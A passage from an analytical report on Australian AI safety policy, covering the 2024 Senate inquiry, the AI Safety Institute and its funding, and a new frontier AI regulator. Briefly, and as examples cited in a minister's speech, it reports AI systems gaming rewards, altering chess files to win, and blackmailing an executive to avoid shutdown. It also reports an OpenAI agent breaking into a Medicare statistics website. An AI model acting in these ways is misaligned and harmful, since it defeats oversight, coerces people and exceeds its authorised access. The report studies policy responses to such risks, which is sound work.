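The reasons for this result had little to do with catastrophe. In paragraphs 2.175 to 2.177, the committee complains of the developers' secrecy, market power, resistance to regulation, use of copyrighted and personal material, and failure to answer its questions. It also mentions the breadth and scale of the models' possible uses, the only reason that comes close to frontier risk. It adds that companies rich enough to build such models can afford to comply. By contrast, the department had proposed covering advanced models because nobody could foresee all their dangers.

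Tony Sheldon, the committee's chair, gave the same emphasis in public. He said general-purpose models "must be treated as high-risk by default", with mandatory testing, but he spoke mainly about copyright and personal data, and called the technology companies "pirates". The advertising trade press gave catastrophe more prominence than he did. Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, opened with the warning of "catastrophic harm" and attributed it to the inquiry, although the committee was largely repeating what governments had said at Bletchley.

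The reasons affect what a law would require. Disclosure may be enough if the main problem is secrecy about training data, but if it is help with chemical weapons, someone has to test for that ability, set a limit and decide what happens when a model exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The committee did not recommend such a stricter tier. Even the basic category of general-purpose AI needed work. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* included the department's description of it among the points the bank wanted clarified.

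### What such a law could have done

*Responsible use of AI*, by the law firm MinterEllison, summarises one of the proposed guardrails as testing before deployment. If Parliament had passed the Act with these guardrails, a regulator could have asked a developer what it had done to check whether its model would help someone design a chemical weapon. Under voluntary arrangements, the company could decline to answer. The Act might also have banned some uses of AI. The department had raised that possibility, but the committee did not recommend it.

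The law's reach would have been limited. Australia could set conditions on selling foreign models to Australians but could not readily stop a laboratory abroad from training one. A system that escaped its developer's control before release might never have been offered for sale in Australia. The guardrails would have applied to developers and deployers but placed no specific duties on end users, so criminal law would still have had to deal with anyone who used a model to plan an attack. The department also proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately.

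Enforcement would also have depended on expertise. When a company reports that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the regulator needs people who can judge whether the tests were any good. An institute was meant largely to provide those people. Without a law, though, an institute could find a dangerous ability and have no power to make the developer fix it. The committee adopted the proposal for a law but not the one for an institute.

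### Pocock, the Coalition and the Greens

Pocock supported all of the chair's recommendations but thought some needed to go "further, faster". In his additional comments, he asked the government to prioritise legislation on the guardrails in the next sitting period. He wrote that the committee had heard "strong evidence" for a national AI safety centre, and quoted Sadler's request for an institute on the British model. His Recommendation 3 was that the government fund such a centre "in the next federal budget".

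Pocock's recommendation was the clearest result the advocates obtained from the inquiry, and unlike the majority's recommendations on AI law, it had a deadline. But it was brief, and Pocock did not say how much funding the centre should get, what its functions should be or whether it should be independent of the industry department. He described its purpose as addressing safety concerns while keeping Australia at the forefront of AI research and development, which is broader than testing frontier models. A government could therefore have met the recommendation with a body quite unlike the one Sadler had described. Pocock's proposal also lacked the weight of a committee recommendation because it was one senator's additional comment.

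James McGrath and Linda Reynolds wrote the only dissent, on behalf of the Coalition, the conservative opposition. In their *Dissenting report*, they called AI an "unprecedented threat" to cyber security and privacy, and accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" about it for two years. The threats they described were scams, breaches of privacy, the loss of intellectual property, and foreign actors using personal data to target Australians. They did not discuss frontier models, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or an institute.

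They wanted lighter regulation than the majority did. They supported an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not, because they expected it to hurt productivity. They also thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were robust enough. That view is reasonable for recruitment software, whose likely harms are well known, but less so for frontier models, which the department had put in a separate category because principles based on foreseeable uses might not cover their dangers.

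David Shoebridge, the deputy chair, wrote the additional comments from the Australian Greens. He was disappointed that the committee had not proposed an overarching strategy, and argued that its focus on high-risk AI had left too little attention for everyday uses. The Greens recommended a national AI strategy, protection against unfair contracts in the creative industries, limits on automated decisions and a plan for AI's environmental effects. They did not mention frontier risk, whereas the advocates of an institute wanted the committee to look harder at the most dangerous kinds of high-risk AI.

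### Sidelined or folded into general regulation

One reading is that the committee sidelined the evidence. It took a definition and a list of commitments from it, gave the request for an institute a single sentence, and justified its strongest recommendations on other grounds. A more charitable reading is that the senators accepted the danger and left it to general regulation. They called preventing catastrophic misuse a key consideration, then recommended the broadest of the available laws and made sure it would cover the models that worried the advocates.

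Good Ancestors' view of the guardrails gives some support to the charitable reading. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the organisation called the department's paper "a substantial increase in maturity" over the government's earlier work, because it acknowledged catastrophic harm and loss of control. In 2025, Good Ancestors Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* still argued for new measures to address the novel risks of general-purpose AI, as well as for strengthening existing regulation where possible. By endorsing a dedicated Act, the committee had backed something the advocates valued, though they had pressed harder for an institute.

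The charitable reading fairly describes how the committee dealt with misuse and the law. It does not explain the committee's treatment of the institute, whose testing and research no guardrail would have done, or of loss of control, which appears in the definition but not in the conclusion. The committee sidelined the evidence on both. Because of the reasons the committee gave for its legal recommendations, a government that preferred to deal with copyright, privacy and transparency through existing laws could also claim to have met most of the stated concerns without passing an AI Act. That government could answer all thirteen recommendations without saying whether Australia should have an institute, a question that only Pocock had put to it directly.

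## The government's response and the AI Safety Institute

The committee reported less than six months before the deadline for a federal election. The advocates used that time to ask for money and promises.

### The campaign before the 2025 election

Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), which the charity sent to the Treasury in January, asked for an institute costing between A$8 million and A$50 million a year. Its case was largely economic, and the danger of catastrophe was the fourth of its five reasons. It said AI might be worth A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and it repeated the charity's argument that an institute would reassure a wary public.

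The charity put the cost at no more than about 0.1 per cent of the yearly benefit. This comparison overstates the case for the proposal, because it sets the cost against everything AI might earn for the country. The relevant figure is how much extra adoption an institute would bring about, which the charity did not estimate.

On 24 March Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act. In a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), the group claimed that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul commitments without an institute. Greg Sadler said Australia had yet to "meet its obligations".

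The claim was wrong about the obligation, since the Seoul Declaration did not require anyone to found an institute. Its count was also doubtful, because Germany and Italy adopted the declaration too and neither appears to have had a national institute in March 2025, although the European Union's AI Office did related work. It would have been fair to complain that Australia still had only a policy department to represent it in the international network.

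The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, an opinion piece from April 2025, repeated the claim and also argued that an AI Act, unlike an institute, risked becoming entangled in a trade dispute. An American trade association whose members include Google and Meta had already complained to President Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk models. The government later created an institute without an Act, though there is no public evidence that it did so for this reason.

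### The announcement and the National AI Plan

Labor won the election in May 2025, and Tim Ayres succeeded Ed Husic as industry minister. On 25 November, one day short of a year after the committee's report, Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* says the institute will evaluate emerging AI capabilities, publish research and advise where laws might need to change. It also says the institute will have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like an enforcement role, but the government later ruled that out.

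A week later, on 2 December, the government released its National AI Plan. Its three goals are to capture the opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. The Institute comes under the third. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the plan favoured voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws over a single comprehensive framework. The industry department had warned in 2024 of the drawbacks of relying on guidance and targeted amendments.

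It is unclear why the government created the Institute. In their announcement, the ministers cited the speed of change in AI, its reach into every part of the economy and the need for public confidence. They did not mention the Senate inquiry, Senator Pocock's recommendation or the Seoul Declaration. The advocates asked for a testing body, Pocock recommended funding one, and the government then set one up, which suggests that the advocates and Pocock may have had some influence.

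Other explanations for the Institute are just as plausible. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that it replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was meant to develop the mandatory guardrails. The government planned to rely on existing regulators and still needed someone to explain the technology to them. It also needed a counterpart to work with the institutes of Australia's partners abroad. The campaign may have kept the idea under discussion, but nothing the ministers published shows that the inquiry persuaded them.

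### The formal response of March 2026

The Australian Government (2026) answered the committee in a document dated March 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It tabled the document in April, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz. The response has seven parts, arranged by theme, and each begins with a list of the recommendations it addresses. The government does not say which of the committee's recommendations it accepts. The part on safety and regulation covers twelve recommendations, including the committee's call for an AI Act and Pocock's call for a safety centre.

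The government in effect rejected the Act. It wrote that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and named privacy, consumer, online safety, workplace and anti-discrimination law among them. It did not discuss how to define high-risk AI or whether the definition should include general-purpose models, which the committee had addressed in Recommendations 2 and 3. It also did not mention the ten guardrails or explain why it no longer wanted them.

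This choice matters more for frontier models than for most AI. A bank that uses a biased lending model can break existing anti-discrimination laws. But a company that trains a model able to help design a pathogen may break none of the listed laws until someone uses the model, and by then the damage may be irreversible.

The Institute received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, so the government intended it to be permanent. Its work would include testing frontier models, advising ministers and regulators, and working with the international network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The government said the Institute "will not be a regulator".

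Good Ancestors had not asked for a regulator either. But the 2025 letter had called for both the institute and an AI Act, and the government delivered only the institute.

### Misuse, loss of control and synthetic DNA

Besides frontier testing, the response contains a few measures on severe risk. The Department of Home Affairs said AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and might create new ones. The department was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and had helped strengthen critical infrastructure and data security. For emergencies involving AI, the government pointed to its general crisis management framework.

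Hunter Jay, who had warned the committee about extinction, replied in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He was glad that an institute was being set up but wrote that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk. The first was misuse, especially engineered pandemics and cyber attacks on infrastructure. The second was loss of control, which he thought could arrive in two to five years. He compared the omission to leaving physical safety out of a report on adopting nuclear power.

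Jay overstated the point about misuse. The government did not ignore biological risk, since it convenes its agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and the passage on national security clearly concerns deliberate harm. He could fairly have called the treatment thin, because the government gave no details of the group's membership, tasks or timetable and did not describe how AI might help someone start an epidemic.

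He was right about loss of control. The response does not discuss systems that deceive their developers or resist correction, or how to align AI with human intentions. Frontier testing could detect such behaviour, and the crisis framework could apply to its consequences, but the government did not connect either measure to the problem. The committee had also left the problem out of its conclusions, so the government would have had little reason to raise it if it was responding only to those.

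Good Ancestors proposed screening imported synthetic DNA. The government's response does not mention screening, although the agriculture department, which runs the import conditions database, contributed to it. The government's later announcements on AI standards and consumer safety in 2026 did not include the proposal either. The synthetic biology group may have considered it, but there is no public sign that the import rules have changed.

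### The Institute at work

The Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and Royal Australian Air Force reservist who previously led the air force's work on AI. In July 2026 Paul Salmon, a specialist in human factors and safety, joined as research lead for safety science. Salmon had publicly supported the March 2025 letter, part of the campaign for an institute. Other staff have worked at Google DeepMind and at Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

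Charlton gave the fullest public account of the Institute's work in a speech to a Sydney conference that month. In the speech, *AI Safety Forum*, he called the Institute "a national testing capability" and said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May Australia had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. These may be the most valuable arrangements for a small institute, since Britain has spent years working out how to test frontier models.

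The speech also filled the gap that Jay had complained about. Charlton said the defining question of AI safety was "whether humans remain in control of what AI does", and gave particular weight to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He offered three examples:

- In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race.
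- In a later experiment, a leading model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the files recording the positions of the pieces and forced its opponent to resign.
- In a simulated company, an AI agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials.

Charlton acknowledged that researchers had engineered the blackmail scenario and that nobody had observed such behaviour outside a test. The examples show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Charlton also argued that AI should need something like an aircraft's airworthiness certificate before it was used in critical infrastructure, but the Institute had no power to issue or refuse one.

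Two research projects address these problems. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, worked with the AI Safety Institute on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. A false output or malicious instruction can spread through a network of agents even if no single company has done anything wrong. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, lists that project as finished on 20 July. CSIRO leads the second project, on how people can oversee and check highly capable systems. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

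Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* adds that the Institute collaborates with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding, but does not name the companies or publish the terms. It also describes several joint testing exercises with other countries. These covered methods for testing general-purpose models, performance in different languages, and the risk that AI agents leak data, commit fraud or assist cyber attacks. The page credits the exercises to Australia and Australian researchers, and some of the work probably predates the Institute. Neither Charlton nor the page named a frontier model that the Institute had tested or gave a test result, so outsiders cannot yet judge how good its testing is.

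The Institute's remit is also wider than the one its advocates proposed. It monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and advises on privacy, consumer protection and workers' rights as well as on frontier models. In a Good Ancestors poll of 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy, reported in Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 58 per cent wanted the Institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms, 31 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11 per cent wanted it to concentrate on broader harms.

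### The dispute over money

At a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question ministers about spending, Pocock asked why the Institute had so much less money than its counterparts and why the government had not announced Conroy's appointment. Dudley-Nicholson reported that the budget was A$29.9 million over four years, slightly more than the figure in the formal response, with only A$3.5 million for the first financial year. Pocock said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

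Ayres replied that the Institute had received "substantial investment" and that its capability would grow. He also defended its place inside a department by saying that Britain and Canada had set up their institutes the same way, a comparison that addresses complaints about its structure better than complaints about its budget.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, had worked on the ADM+S submission to the 2024 inquiry. In July, in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), she called the Institute "a critical step" but doubted that its funding matched the speed of AI development and the range of problems it had to cover. She added Singapore to the comparison and noted that OpenAI alone had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Speakers at the conference where Charlton gave his speech had strongly supported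 a much larger budget.

| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | about A$7.5 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Singapore | about A$11 million a year | about A$11 million |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million |

Testing a model costs the same whatever the size of the country, so total spending matters more than spending per person. Australia spends about as much per person as Canada, which has roughly one and a half times its population, but Britain's total spending is about sixteen times Australia's. The Institute gets slightly less than A$8 million a year, the bottom of the range that Good Ancestors had requested.

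Low funding could also make recruitment harder. In the Good Ancestors poll, more than half of respondents said that a budget below A$10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the Institute. The Institute has still hired people from leading organisations, so the threshold was probably less firm than respondents said. Weatherall saw problems beyond funding, and also wanted a legal duty of care for online services and action on digital exclusion.

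### The Medicare breach and a second inquiry

The government's approach began to change within days of Charlton's speech. On 15 July, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. They also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. At that stage the detailed rules mostly concerned data centres and their use of energy and water. Five days later ministers published consumer safety priorities that covered online harms, privacy, work, consumer law and automated decisions, but included no new duties specific to frontier models.

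On 20 August Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The conservative opposition had proposed it, according to the Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Baker McKenzie listed national security, cyber security, data sovereignty, copyright and the adequacy of existing laws among the committee's subjects. The list does not include catastrophic risk or loss of control, but national security could cover catastrophic risk, and the committee was free to examine anything it considered related to AI.

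On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. The government did not learn of the break-in until September, when OpenAI wrote to a generic public inbox. In July, after the break-in but before the government knew about it, Charlton urged his audience to deal with such behaviour while it was "still confined to the testing lab".

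The breach showed that an agent could do unauthorised damage in Australia even though no Australian company had adopted it, and that the government depended on a foreign developer to find out. It was far from a catastrophe, and it was not clearly a loss of control, since OpenAI may have been able to stop the agent.

In October the new committee sent the prime minister early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This would give Australia some leverage, but only over companies that chose to train there. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that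 the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reported that it would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company wanting to operate in Australia, with financial penalties that the government had yet to specify. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six standards. Companies would have to:

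1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models;
3. report cybersecurity incidents to the government;
4. permit independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. adapt as the standards change with the technology.

Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. This was the government's first proposal for a binding duty aimed at an element of loss of control. The standards revive several ideas from the abandoned guardrails, such as risk management and outside assessment, and apply them to the companies that build the most capable models. The government had not explained how the regulator would work with the Institute, which has the technical staff needed for such assessments.

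It is much clearer what led to the regulator than what led to the Institute. Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the breach, and his government accepted every recommendation from a review of the breach, including possible changes to criminal law. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia attracted the computing used to train frontier models. She named copyright licensing as the main obstacle.

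The joint committee delivered its final report later that month. It made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes a statement in which he complained that the major parties were "not taking the risks of AI seriously". The demands it quotes concern data centres and copyright, and include a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue.
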